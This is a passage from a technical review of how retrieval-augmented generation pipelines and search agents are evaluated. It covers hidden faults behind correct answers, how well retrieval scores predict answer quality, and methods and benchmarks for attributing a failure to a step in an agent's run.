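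Guessing is unlikely to be the main explanation, even though about half of the traces in *GRACE* came from multiple-choice exams and Yeadon and colleagues excluded multiple-choice questions to limit guessing. In *GRACE*, the share of flawed traces that ended in a correct answer was slightly higher on the document questions (51.6%) than on the exams (47.3%).

The physics result is also uncertain. It rests on 24 solutions, and the lead author settled the labels for 16 of them. The physicists and the language models that reviewed the solutions agreed in only 79% of cases on whether there was an error. Still, the study gives good reason not to treat every right answer with a flawed trace as a lucky guess.

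### Finding hidden faults without reference answers

A company's users don't supply reference answers, so Naveed and colleagues built RAGLog, a tool that looks for faults using only a pipeline's logs. Simple rules check, for example, whether the rewriter dropped a name or added a date. An embedding model measures how closely the question, chunks and answer match in meaning. A small language model, Claude Haiku 5.5, then makes five more detailed checks.

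One of these checks follows the evidence through the pipeline. The model lists each piece of information the question requires, then checks the chunks and the answer to find the stage at which any piece was lost. Statistical classifiers trained on 1,000 labelled runs combine all the measurements into a verdict for each stage.

The researchers compared RAGLog with two coding agents, Claude Code running Haiku 5.5 and Codex running GPT-5.5. The agents received the same logs and the definitions of a faulty stage.

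| | RAGLog | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 on ordinary runs | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Precision on ordinary runs | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Recall on ordinary runs | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| F1 on runs with injected faults | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Found a real fault behind a wrong answer | 85% | 63% | 58% |
| Found a real fault behind a right answer | 71% | 29% | 16% |

Here precision is the share of flagged stages that were faulty, and recall is the share of faulty stages that the tool flagged. RAGLog's advantage was largest in runs where the answer was right despite a fault. It found a real fault in 144 of those 202 runs, compared with 59 for Claude Code and 32 for Codex. It also raised more false alarms, flagging about 14% of the runs that had no fault, compared with about 5% for the agents.

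The comparison somewhat favours RAGLog, because its classifiers were trained on labels produced in much the same way as the test labels, while the agents were given no labelled examples. On pipelines absent from its training data, RAGLog's F1 fell to 0.67, which was still higher than either agent's. RAGLog also cannot yet analyse search agents that choose and repeat their own steps.

An experiment by Yeadon and colleagues may help explain why the agents missed so many hidden faults. They gave seven language models 82 physics solutions with flawed reasoning and wrong answers. In one condition the models also received the true answer, and in another the researchers falsely labelled the solution's own answer as correct. The share of solutions in which the models reported an error was 66 percentage points lower in the second condition, although the reasoning was identical. Models apparently check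 reasoning less critically when its conclusion is presented as correct. The judges who labelled the RAG runs also had the reference answers, so they may have missed some faults in runs that produced right answers.

### When a hidden fault will cause trouble

A hidden fault matters for later questions if it is likely to recur and whatever compensated for it may be absent next time. The model's memory can make up for a poor retriever on public facts but not on a firm's private rules, as with system Z in the earlier table. Memory is also unreliable for facts that have changed since the model was trained.

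A shortcut may stop working when the collection grows. If the passages described several animals, a system that had skipped the nature reserve could no longer pick out the bonobo. A misspelled name is fairly harmless while the search has only one close match, but it could matter more at a firm with two products whose names are nearly the same. The chatbot with the wrong exchange rate will give a wrong answer when someone asks for a company's revenue instead of which company is larger.

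By contrast, a mistake that a model notices and corrects in its reasoning may need no repair, if the model corrects such mistakes reliably. False side remarks in the reply can do harm straight away. A grader that looks only for "90 days" would accept an answer that also invents a requirement for a doctor's signature, and the employee might then get a signature they don't need.

Developers can change the evidence to test whether a right answer depends on memory. For example, they could replace 90 days with 75 in a copy of the leave policy and ask the question again. If the chatbot still answers "90 days", it did not get the figure from the edited policy.

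## Do component scores predict the final answer?

Testing a retriever alone is much cheaper than testing a whole system. Once people have marked the useful passages for a set of questions, a program can score any number of retrievers against those marks. A full run needs a language model to answer every question and a grader to check every answer. *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (Hsu, Yang and Lin, 2026) puts the cost of one run of an existing GPT-5 agent on 830 hard questions at $400. Developers can avoid paying for a full run each time they compare retrievers if retrieval scores predict answers well. Otherwise, a team could spend months on a better retriever without improving the answers.

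### Counting the facts an answer needs

The best evidence that retrieval scores predict answer quality comes from long answers, and from scores that count distinct facts retrieved rather than relevant passages. Suppose a report on parental leave needs four facts. One retriever returns five chunks that all give the number of days. Another returns three chunks with a different needed fact in each, plus two irrelevant chunks. The first has perfect precision, but the second allows a more complete report because it provides three of the four facts instead of one.

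Ju, Verberne and colleagues (2025) built a test of this kind, called CRUX, in *Controlled Retrieval-augmented Context Evaluation for Long-form RAG*. They started with summaries that people had written from several news articles. A language model turned each summary into a broad request and a list of specific questions that a good report should answer. CRUX measures coverage, the share of these questions that can be answered from a text, for both the retrieved passages and the report.

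Researchers ran 21 retrieval pipelines with the same generator, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and used Kendall's tau to compare the pipelines' rankings by passage coverage and by report completeness. Tau is the share of pipeline pairs that both measures put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. It was 0.68 on 50 requests from one collection and 0.84 on 100 requests from another. Ignoring ties, the pipeline whose passages had better coverage also wrote the more complete report in 84% of pairs on the first collection and 92% on the second.

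In another test with 48 randomly assembled sets of passages, coverage had a tau of 0.68 with the quality of the report, while recall and two other standard relevance scores had 0.56 to 0.58. But when the generator received 20 passages, tau for coverage fell to 0.60 on the first collection, where an ordinary relevance score reached 0.70, and to 0.56 on the second. The correlations for coverage may also be somewhat inflated, because a language model judged the passages and the reports against the same questions, so a badly written question could affect both scores in the same way.

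CRUX also estimates how much retrieval can help. With no passages, the generator's reports covered 21% to 27% of the questions. The best real pipelines raised this to about 45%, and a perfect set of passages raised it to 62% to 65%. Better retrieval would therefore have helped a good deal, but even with perfect passages the generator left out more than a third of what it could have used.

In *Beyond Relevance*, Samuel, Yates and colleagues (2026) tested whether the relationship holds in more complicated systems. They combined each of five retrievers with one of two rerankers or none, making 15 search setups, and ran these with four pipelines that wrote answers using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Their main retrieval score, α-nDCG, gives credit for each required fact in the results, with more credit near the top of the list and less if an earlier document already contained the fact.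 They correlated each setup's average score with the average share of required facts in the final answers.

| Pipeline | How it searches | Correlation on report requests | Correlation on short questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Researcher, one query | once, with the user's request | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| GPT-Researcher, three queries | adds two queries of its own | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Bullet List | writes ten queries | 0.46 | 0.87 |
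| LangGraph | searches repeatedly to fill gaps | 0.29 | not tested |

On the report requests, the correlation fell as the language model did more of the searching. With only 15 setups, these figures are imprecise. The 95% interval for the correlation of 0.29 runs from about −0.26 to 0.70, even assuming the setups are independent. Bullet List is the exception on short questions, probably because its ten queries mostly rephrased a simple request instead of exploring new aspects of it.

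LangGraph's reports depended less on the retriever but weren't better. They contained 49% of the required facts with both its weakest search setup and one of its stronger ones. Its best result was 57%, compared with 61% for the pipeline that searched once. A developer who can't replace a poor retriever might still want a system like LangGraph, but repeated searching did not fully make up for poor retrieval here.

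In a test with videos, search setups with better scores led to articles with slightly fewer of the required facts (a correlation of −0.58), although more of what the articles said was correct (0.65). The topics were major news events that the model had probably learned about in training, so it could supply many facts without the videos. All ten setups produced articles with 87% to 91% of the required facts, so there was little difference to predict.

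### Better search without better answers

In *Improving Text Retrieval Precision and Answer Accuracy in Question Answering Systems*, Bilotti and Nyberg (2008) of Carnegie Mellon University greatly improved the retriever in OpenEphyra, but the system's final answers barely improved. OpenEphyra extracted answers from sentences, which it found by keyword search. They replaced this search with one that also checked grammatical roles. For "Who was the first person to reach the South Pole?", the new search looked for sentences in which a person did the reaching and the South Pole was the place reached.

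Mean average precision, which is higher when a retriever ranks useful sentences near the top, rose from 0.32 to 0.55. But the top answer was correct for only 12 of the 91 questions, up from 10, and the mean reciprocal rank of the correct answer fell slightly. OpenEphyra extracted no answer for 42 questions. Of the 43 other questions on which retrieval improved, the answer's rank improved for 10, stayed the same for 20 and got worse for 13.

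Better search results made little difference on some questions because the extractor ignored sentences with no recognised name of the right type. When the question was where the Salton Sea is, the new search found a sentence calling it the largest lake in California. OpenEphyra's name recogniser failed to mark "California" as a place, so the extractor ignored the sentence and took places from sentences about other seas. When the question was who first ran a mile in under four minutes, the old search had ranked 14 useless sentences above the first useful one. The extractor was already ignoring 13 of them because they contained no person's name, so removing all 14 moved the right answer up by only one place.

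Bilotti and Nyberg concluded that retrieval and extraction need closer coordination. A current language model would easily understand the sentence about California, so this mismatch is now less of a problem. But passages that resemble the right one can still mislead a generator. When Bilotti and Nyberg asked for the date of President Herbert Hoover's death, the new search also returned sentences about the death of J. Edgar Hoover, the first director of the FBI, and these pushed the right answer down.

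The drop in exact match that Muthyam found when retrieving more chunks was sharpest with 120-token chunks. Going from three chunks to five raised the share of prompts containing the answer from 77% to 82%, but exact match fell from 50% to 20%. The prompt put the question after the chunks, and the software cut off anything beyond 512 tokens, so some of the longer prompts may have lost the question. Part of the drop may therefore be due to truncation rather than distraction by the extra chunks.

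Another of Muthyam's experiments supports this explanation. Muthyam kept the number of chunks fixed and replaced some of them with random ones. As the chance of replacement rose from 10% to 30%, the share of questions with a chunk from the right source fell from 71% to 56%, and F1 fell from 0.55 to 0.44. Retrieval and answer quality fell together when the prompts stayed about the same length. The first experiment is a good reason to check the length limit, but weak evidence that retrieving more of the relevant text harms answers.

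In *Assessing the Downstream Utility of Evidence-Aware Retrieval in RAG*, Ghosh, Mukhopadhyay and Chatterjee (2026) present more recent evidence against relying on retrieval scores. They took search results that 11 teams had submitted to a TREC contest and had one language model, Gemma 3, write answers from each team's results on 18 topics. They scored the retrievers once with credit for any relevant passage, and once with credit only for relevant passages with evidence that helped answer the question.

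The stricter score agreed somewhat better with the ranking of the final answers. Tau rose from 0.24 to 0.35 with one LLM judge and to 0.42 with another, although both increases could be due to chance. Neither score helped predict how well the systems would do on a new topic. Ghosh and colleagues fitted 60 linear models, covering different prompts, generators and judges, and all predicted worse than a simple average.

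They then used each score to choose a retriever on some topics and checked the answers on the others. With a standard prompt, choosing by the stricter score did not lead to better answers. With a prompt that asked for more of the distinct facts in the passages, it led to answers with 3 to 6 percentage points more of the essential facts, depending on the judge. The retrievers and the generator were the same both times, so the wording of the prompt can determine whether a retrieval score is useful. However, on the four topics set aside for choosing a prompt, answers from the second prompt had covered slightly fewer essential facts than those from the standard one, so a team might well not have used it.

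These results conflict less with those of Samuel and colleagues than they seem to. Samuel and colleagues included some deliberately simple setups, and large differences in retrieval quality are easier to detect in the answers. Ghosh and colleagues compared contest entries, which may have been closer in quality. Evaluators can sometimes use a retrieval score to rule out a poor retriever even when the score is too crude for choosing between two good ones.

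### Letting the generator grade the passages

A passage can be relevant to a question without helping the generator answer it. *Evaluating Retrieval Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Salemi and Zamani, 2024) therefore proposes eRAG, which grades each retrieved passage by its effect on the generator. The evaluator gives the generator the question and one passage, grades its answer, and uses the grade as the passage's label. The evaluator can then calculate precision or any other retrieval score from the labels.

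One study compared four ways of labelling passages on several datasets. On one set of real Google searches, with keyword search and 50 passages per question, this was the highest rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between any retrieval score and the quality of the final answer.

| A passage counts as useful if... | Highest tau |
|---|---|
| the generator answers correctly from it alone (eRAG) | 0.53 |
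| it contains the reference answer | 0.36 |
| it comes from a page that people marked as relevant | 0.22 |
| a language model judges it relevant | 0.06 |

The human labels were at a disadvantage because people had marked whole Wikipedia pages, and the researchers counted every passage from a marked page as relevant. The judge in the last row was Mistral 7B, a small model by current standards, and the generator had only 60 million parameters. The methods might therefore rank differently today.

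eRAG is also closer to a set of small end-to-end tests than to a pure component score. It needs a reference answer, and the labels may change with the generator. If the generator already knows an answer from training, it may answer correctly whatever the passage contains, and eRAG will credit the retriever. Conversely, two passages that answer a question only in combination may both get zero. The correlation fell as the number of passages grew, which Salemi and Zamani attribute to labelling each passage separately when the generator uses them all together.

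### Swapping retrievers and models on one collection

Search agents make the final answer even harder to predict from component scores, because they can search again after a poor result. *BrowseComp-Plus* replaces the changing live web with a fixed set of 100,195 documents, so researchers can change the retriever and the model separately.

To build it, the researchers asked OpenAI's o3 to find web pages supporting each clue in BrowseComp's questions. Fourteen students then spent over 400 hours checking that the pages were enough to answer each question, and 830 questions passed. The researchers added misleading documents by searching the web for parts of each question. In the main tests, each search returned the first 512 tokens of five documents.

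The table compares BM25, a long-established formula that ranks documents by the query words they contain, with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a modern embedding model. Recall here is the share of the evidence documents that the agent retrieved during its whole run.

| Language model | Accuracy with BM25 | Accuracy with Qwen3 | Gain in points | Recall with BM25 | Recall with Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
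| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 14.2 | 61.7% | 79.0% |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | 14.2 | 56.6% | 73.2% |
| gpt-oss-120B, high effort | 28.7% | 42.9% | 14.2 | 35.5% | 52.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.3% | 36.8% | 22.4 | 21.3% | 47.3% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% | 20.6 | 23.0% | 50.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 20.8 | 16.4% | 36.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5% | 33.0% | 17.5 | 21.5% | 40.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% | 28.7% | 9.6 | 22.8% | 35.3% |
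| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% | 10.4% | 6.9 | 3.1% | 7.8% |
| Search-R1-32B | 3.9% | 10.4% | 6.5 | 2.6% | 10.2% |

The better retriever helped every model, and most models also needed fewer searches with it. The researchers tested five retrievers with the two weakest models, Qwen3-32B and Search-R1. With both models, the retrievers ranked in the same order by final score as by their separate test scores.

However, the separate test did not predict the size of the gain well. With the full question as the query, Qwen3 found 14.5% of the evidence documents in its top five results and BM25 found 1.2%. Despite this twelvefold difference, the accuracy of the final answers differed by only 14 points. GPT-5 found 62% of the evidence with BM25 by writing its own queries and searching about 23 times per question, so a good agent can evidently make up for much of a retriever's weakness.

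An agent's recall over a whole run depends on its language model as well as its retriever. At high reasoning effort, gpt-oss-20B made about 24 searches per question, compared with 2 at low effort. With the same Qwen3 retriever, recall rose from 17% to 49% and accuracy from 13% to 35%. *Rerank Before You Reason* (2026) likewise found that more reasoning consistently raised recall and accuracy, even with the same amount of reranking.

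A fixed collection also lets researchers check whether incomplete labels distort retrieval scores. The researchers added millions of general web pages, bringing the total to 9.8 million. Nobody had judged the new pages, so they counted as irrelevant, and the embedding model's recall in its top five fell from 14.5% to 11.6%. That fall could be misleading if some of the new pages were useful, but the accuracy of the two agents tested also fell, from 10.4% to 7.1% for one agent and 8.3% for the other. BM25's recall and the accuracy of the agents using it both rose. In this case, retrieval scores moved in the same direction as accuracy despite the missing labels.

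*Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research* (2026) later tested two open-source agents with five retrievers and found that BM25, with suitable settings, beat the neural methods in most cases. The best combination used BM25 to search short passages instead of whole documents. BM25 had come last by a wide margin in the original separate test of the retrievers, so a team relying on that test would have rejected it.

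Hsu and colleagues also kept BM25 but adjusted its settings for long documents. Their agent could look through up to 1,000 results per search and open any document. With this setup, GPT-5's accuracy was 74.6%, compared with 58.3% for the original BM25 agent and 73.0% for the original agent with Qwen3, all graded by the same judge. With GPT-5.5, accuracy reached 83.1%.

Their results also show that high recall does not guarantee high accuracy. Searches by Claude Haiku 4.5 returned 94% of the evidence documents, but its accuracy was only 55%. Claude Opus 4.7's searches returned 81%, and its accuracy was 70%. Across the nine models they tested, the correlation between this recall and accuracy, calculated from the published figures, is about zero. Recall was above 80% for every model, so it had little room to vary. It also counted all 1,000 results of a search, although the agent at first saw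 only five. If recall counts only the documents whose excerpts the agent looked at, the correlation is about 0.45. In the original tests, the agent saw part of every document included in recall, which helps explain why recall and accuracy were so much closer there.

Designing a retriever for agents can bring large gains. *AgentIR* (2026) presents a retriever that reads the agent's reasoning along with its query. The Tongyi-DR agent reached 66.3% accuracy with this retriever, compared with 48.7% with the general-purpose embedding model it was based on and 34.0% with BM25. The agent averaged 26 searches with the new retriever and 33 with BM25. A test that uses only the original question as the query would miss this advantage, because it gives the retriever no reasoning to read.

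### Checking the metrics against people

Another difficulty is that automatic metrics, such as those from Ragas and RAGChecker, may not measure what their names suggest. *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (Brabant, 2026) compared metrics from four software libraries with human ratings of a telecom company's RAG system. Two raters scored the system's answers to 96 questions from 1 to 5, and their scores correlated at 0.85.

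The correlation between retrieval scores and the ratings depended heavily on how the evaluator measured retrieval success. It was only 0.05 when any passage from the right document counted as a success. Some of the company's documents ran to thousands of words, so a passage from the right document could easily lack the answer. The correlation was 0.35 when the evaluator measured the share of the marked words that the system had retrieved. With so few questions, the 95% interval for that figure runs from roughly 0.15 to 0.5.

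RAGChecker's claim recall, the share of the reference answer's claims found in the passages, correlated much better with the ratings, at nearly 0.7. Brabant doubts that this reflects retrieval quality alone. A metric that ignored the passages and just scored easy questions high and hard ones low would also correlate with the ratings, because easy questions tend to get better answers. But it would give every retriever the same average, so it couldn't help choose between them. Brabant tested only one system and could not rule this out. The faithfulness metrics, which don't use the reference answer, correlated only weakly with the ratings, and a low correlation is easier to interpret.

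The remedy is to run several systems on the same questions and check whether the system with the better answer to each question also gets the higher metric score. Some of the correlations in *Beyond Relevance* have the same weakness as Brabant's. Samuel and colleagues found topic-level correlations of 0.26 to 0.56 between retrieval scores and final-answer scores, but they pooled the scores from all the topics. An easy topic could raise both scores for all 15 search setups, even if the choice of setup made no difference. Their correlations across setups, in the earlier table, avoid this problem because they ran every setup on the same topics.

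It is unclear how much question difficulty inflates such results. *Failing Forward* identified the hardest quarter of questions for retrievers, for language models writing answers and for LLM judges. About half of the questions in each group were hard for that task only, close to the 56% expected if the three kinds of difficulty were unrelated. However, the language models answered without passages, so the study can't show whether questions that are hard to search for are also hard to answer in a RAG system.

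Even good evidence about the passages may not show whether the answers improved. Ghosh and colleagues used a filter to replace passages that lacked useful evidence with lower-ranked ones that had it. As a control, they swapped similar passages at random. Human annotators found useful evidence in 14 of 15 sampled passages that only the filter had kept, against 11 or 12 of 15 that only the control had kept. Two LLMs then graded the same answers. Qwen3-30B's grades showed that the filter increased the share of essential facts in the answers by 2.9 percentage points, while Claude Sonnet 5's showed no change. The two sets of grades agreed on whether the filter had helped or harmed for only 8 of the 18 topics.

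## Can a failure be traced to one component or step?

Average scores can help a developer choose a retriever, but they don't show why a system got a particular question wrong. To find out, the developer has to look for the responsible step in that run. In a serial pipeline, it is sensible to attribute the failure to the earliest module that lost the answer. An agent that searches repeatedly may recover from an early mistake, or miss a later chance to recover, so it may be defensible to attribute the failure to more than one step. Experts who read the same failed run agree fairly well on the responsible component but less well on the exact step. Language models are also worse at identifying the step than the component.

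### Definitions of the responsible step

*When Failures Propagate* (Pothuru, Setty and Vidra, 2026) uses a question that takes three hops, each a search and what the agent learns from it. The question asks for the president of a new country, identified only as the one that partnered with Satyo Husodo's birth country in a Commission on Truth and Friendship. The agent has to find that Satyo Husodo was born in Indonesia, that Indonesia's partner was East Timor, and that East Timor's president was Francisco Guterres.

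Suppose an agent fails on this question in the following (invented) way:

1. At hop 1, it searches for Satyo Husodo's birthplace and correctly notes Indonesia.
2. At hop 2, it searches for "truth commission" without mentioning Indonesia, and notes South Africa from a page about a different commission.
3. At hop 3, it searches for the commission and South Africa's president. One result says that Indonesia's partner was East Timor, but the agent overlooks this and answers with the South African president's name.

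| Responsible step | Hop | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The earliest error behind the wrong answer | 2 | The query left out Indonesia |
| The earliest step where a change could rescue the run | 1 | A search for both the man and the commission might have found East Timor |
| The step at which failure became inevitable | 3 | Until then, the agent could still have noticed East Timor |
| Any step where a repair works | 1, 2 or 3 | A suitable change at any hop could lead to the right answer |
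| All the steps that contributed | 2 and 3 | The agent made one mistake at each |

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the first definition. Someone has to judge what counts as an error and whether that error led to the wrong answer.

*HPFA* (Zhu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) uses the second approach, which replaces that judgment with an experiment. It keeps the steps before step j, replaces step j, and has the model regenerate everything after it. The root cause is the earliest step for which some replacement leads to a correct answer. Later steps may also be repairable, but the paper treats them as consequences of the first.

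Taken literally, this definition can select a correct step, such as hop 1 in the example. The agent might even write a better query at hop 2 on its second attempt regardless of what the developer changed at hop 1. In practice, Zhu and colleagues compare the failed run with a successful one on the same question and test only the steps where the two differ. If the successful run also began by finding Indonesia, they would start testing at hop 2.

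Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the third definition in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*. If one component invents a fact and a later component meant to catch such errors misses it, this definition attributes the failure to the later one, because the system could have recovered until then. This would be useful to a developer who wants better checks, but not to one who wants fewer invented facts.

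In many failures, no step before the end makes success impossible. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, replayed 596 failed runs of customer-service agents, looking for the first database change after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right result. Only 66 runs (11%) had such a change. In most of the others, the agent stopped while the task was still achievable. Steps that rule out success are probably even rarer in question answering, where searching doesn't alter the documents and an agent can usually recover until it answers.

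The fourth definition accepts several answers. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) gives the example of an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Either reading the policy at step 5 or issuing the right amount at step 40 could have made the run succeed. The fifth definition requires a complete list of the steps that contributed to the failure. In *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026), annotators mark every such step, including each repetition when an agent keeps sending a query that has already failed.

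### How far people agree

Chen and colleagues built a benchmark, TraceElephant, from 220 failed runs of three agent systems. Three experts identified the responsible component and the decisive step in each run. Their initial agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance), was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step. They then discussed the uncertain cases until all three agreed on the published labels.

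*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that such disagreement can be legitimate. One expert may fault an agent for writing code instead of searching the web first, while another considers both approaches acceptable. In the study, three experts independently annotated 289 failed runs and could flag as many steps as they wished. Of the steps flagged by at least one expert, all three flagged 16.2%, exactly two flagged 27.8%, and only one flagged 56.1%. These shares imply that when one expert flagged a step, a randomly chosen second expert had also flagged it only about 48% of the time.

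The two studies gave annotators different instructions, which probably explains part of the contrast. Chen and colleagues wanted one step per run and had a rule for choosing it, whereas In and colleagues deliberately gave no guidance on the correct approach. When only one expert flagged a step, the others may sometimes have overlooked it, since the longer runs averaged 33 steps and took about half an hour each to annotate. Nobody reran the systems to see whether changing the flagged steps would have helped. The results are good evidence that experts apply different standards, but weaker evidence that the failures had several causes.

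Other annotations suggest that a single run often contains several errors. According to *CatchBench* (2026), people marked 841 errors in 148 runs from the TRAIL benchmark, an average of almost six per run.

In and colleagues therefore rank the steps by how many experts flagged them, and score a language model on how closely its own ranking matches. They ran each model three times per failure and ranked the steps by how often the model chose them. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the longer runs and 0.79 on the shorter ones, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for a random ranking. Combining models from different companies worked better still.

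They conclude that models had seemed bad at this task mainly because earlier benchmarks accepted only one answer. However, their score gives partial credit for a roughly correct ranking, so it can't be compared with the share of runs in which a model finds the decisive step. A developer could reasonably use the ranking as a list of places to look for the cause of a failure.

### How often models find the labelled step

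Who&When, from 2025, is the best-known benchmark with one answer per failure. It has 184 failed runs of multi-agent systems, each labeled with the responsible agent and the decisive step. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) reports that 126 runs come from automatically generated systems and 58 from hand-crafted ones. The first group averages 9 steps per run and the second 29. Naagarajan and Streif cite initial accuracies of 25.5% and 8.8% for identifying the decisive step in the two groups. *AgenTracer* later introduced a small model trained for the task, which outperformed much larger models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro by up to 18.18%.

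Zheng and colleagues tested more recent models with ordinary prompts.

| Model | Right agent, short runs | Right step, short runs | Right agent, long runs | Right step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 50.8% | 57.1% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1% | 42.9% | 67.9% | 28.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
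| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

The best step accuracies were 52.4% on short runs (33 of 63) and 39.3% on long ones (11 of 28), roughly two and four times the initial results. These percentages are imprecise because the samples are small. The 95% interval for long runs is about 24% to 58%.

Finding the right agent is easier than finding the right step, because one agent may act many times in a run, so a model can pick the wrong step but still name the right agent. Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 82% of the long runs but the right step in only 36%. Knowing the agent may be enough to send a problem to the right team, though the team would still have to find the mistake.

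Missing information explains some of the attribution errors. Who&When records what each agent wrote but not the instructions and messages it received. Chen and colleagues estimate that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the failures in Who&When from such logs. TraceElephant records these inputs too. When they gave GPT-4o its full logs instead of only the agents' outputs, the model's accuracy rose from 54% to 66% in identifying the component responsible and from 17% to 30% in identifying the step.

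Letting the tool rerun parts of a failed run raised step accuracy only from 30.3% to 33.3%. The tool changed the input to a suspected step and checked whether the next three steps improved. It did not continue the run to the end, so the test could not show whether the correction would have changed the final result.

A method may also score well without reading the run. Naagarajan and Streif found that always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time on some sets of labelled failures. The rule does well because of how researchers assign the labels. In Naagarajan and Streif's own set, when replay found no decisive step, they by convention labelled the point where the agent gave up, which comes at the end of the run. When replay could confirm a decisive step, the rule's accuracy fell to near chance. They recommend subtracting the accuracy of the best rule based only on position,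 such as always naming the first, middle or last step, from a method's accuracy. Several published methods still had a clear advantage on some test sets after this correction, but on runs where the agent had given up, the methods they tested gained nothing over the rule.

### Labels made by injecting errors

Researchers can avoid disputes between annotators by causing the failure themselves. *Who&When Pro* (2026), a larger successor to Who&When, contains 12,326 failures made this way. It replays successful runs exactly up to a chosen step, adds an instruction to the agent's prompt to make it commit an error at that step, and then lets the run continue. It keeps a run only if the final result changes from success to failure, as *ReCast* (2026) explains. The label is the step with the injected error.

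The collection covers text, images and video, 26 existing benchmarks, 15 agent frameworks and 18 kinds of error. Labeling it by hand would have taken one annotator about 6,000 hours, at the half hour per long run that In and colleagues' experts needed.

Pothuru and colleagues apply the same idea to question answering in a benchmark called AgenticRAG-FP. They take a run in which the agent answered correctly, inject a fault at hop 1, 2 or 3, and let the agent continue. The agent writes its later queries in response to the fault, so it may carry the mistake forward or correct it. They then test whether a diagnostic method can identify the hop where they injected the fault.

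In the first experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered three-hop questions from MuSiQue, the dataset built to avoid shortcuts. The researchers removed the retrieved passages, replaced them with irrelevant ones, or added a false claim or outdated information. The agent still answered correctly after 484 of the 584 injected faults, leaving 100 failures to diagnose.

They compared three methods:

- The coverage method checks how many words of the correct final answer appear in the evidence at each hop, and chooses the earliest hop with too few.
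- An LLM judge reads the whole run and names the earliest hop where the agent went wrong.
- Single-hop repair repeats the search at one hop, keeps the evidence from all the others, and makes the agent answer again. It tries the earliest hop first and chooses the first one whose repair gives a correct answer.

All three methods had access to the correct answer, which a developer investigating a live system might not have. The table shows how many faults each one located.

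| Method | Fault at hop 1 (43 failures) | Fault at hop 2 (36) | Fault at hop 3 (21) | Total (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 39 | 0 | 0 | 39 |
| LLM judge | 11 | 9 | 9 | 29 |
| Single-hop repair | 22 | 9 | 10 | 41 |
| Always naming hop 1 | 43 | 0 | 0 | 43 |

The coverage method's accuracy was 0.91 at hop 1 and 0.00 at hops 2 and 3. It chose hop 1 in 96 of the 100 failures, because the first hop of a multi-hop question rarely contains the final answer even when nothing is wrong. For example, a page on Satyo Husodo's birthplace would not normally mention East Timor's president. An evaluation that injected faults only at hop 1 would have missed the method's failure at later hops.

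No method beat always naming hop 1, although that rule's total depends on how many failures came from each hop. The judge did no better at hops 1 and 2 than random guessing among three hops. The failures at the three hops came from mostly different questions, so the table can't show whether later faults are harder to locate.

In the second experiment, the researchers altered a single fact in otherwise relevant passages, a change that is harder to spot. They ran two agents on MuSiQue and HotpotQA and made 527 such changes, 177 of which led to wrong answers. Only 60 of those answers contained the false fact. The other 117 were wrong in some other way, so a developer could not have found the fault by searching the passages for the wrong answer.

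This experiment included a fourth method, which repairs one hop and then lets the agent redo all later hops. Neither repair method tested hop 3, so the comparison covers only the first two hops.

| Method | False fact at hop 1 (91 failures) | False fact at hop 2 (51) | Total (142) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 91 | 0 | 91 |
| LLM judge | 39 | 25 | 64 |
| Single-hop repair | 80 | 30 | 110 |
| Repair and redo later hops | 84 | 7 | 91 |

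At hop 2, single-hop repair had an accuracy of 0.59 and the judge 0.49. Repair alone was right on 11 failures and the judge alone on 6, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.33). Repair did much better at hop 1, but it also tried that hop first.

Repairing one hop and redoing the later ones located only 7 of the 51 faults at hop 2. The researchers had altered the passages in the run but not the document collection, so if the method repaired hop 1, the agent would search again at hop 2 and could find the correct fact. The method would then choose hop 1, which had never been faulty. Defining the fault as the earliest step where a change could rescue the run has the same problem.

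Single-hop repair has the opposite weakness. In the invented run, correcting only hop 2 would leave the agent with hop 3's evidence about South Africa's president. The agent might still answer incorrectly, in which case the method would miss the original mistake at hop 2.

The methods also gave different results on a real run of the Satyo Husodo question. The researchers replaced "East Timor" with an unrelated name, "Chris Harrison", in the hop 2 passages. The agent then said that the evidence did not give the president's name. The coverage method and the method that redid later hops both chose hop 1, the judge chose hop 3, and only single-hop repair chose hop 2.

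### Clues left by the injection

A method can also locate an injected error by recognising how it was made. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple classifier that counts the words in one step at a time, giving more weight to distinctive ones. The classifier had no access to the task and did not compare steps, so it could not detect that an agent had declared a book ready to be placed when an earlier step showed that the agent hadn't found it.

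From the agent's reasoning alone, the classifier found the injected error in all 311 runs of ALFAgent, which plays a text game, and in 95.2% of 3,276 runs of smolagents. These are the two text systems in Who&When Pro that record the agent's reasoning. GPT-4.1, which read the whole run, found the error in only 58.8% of the ALFAgent runs. The most useful words for the classifier were ordinary ones such as "already", "so" and "now". An agent told to make an error apparently writes a little differently from one working normally.

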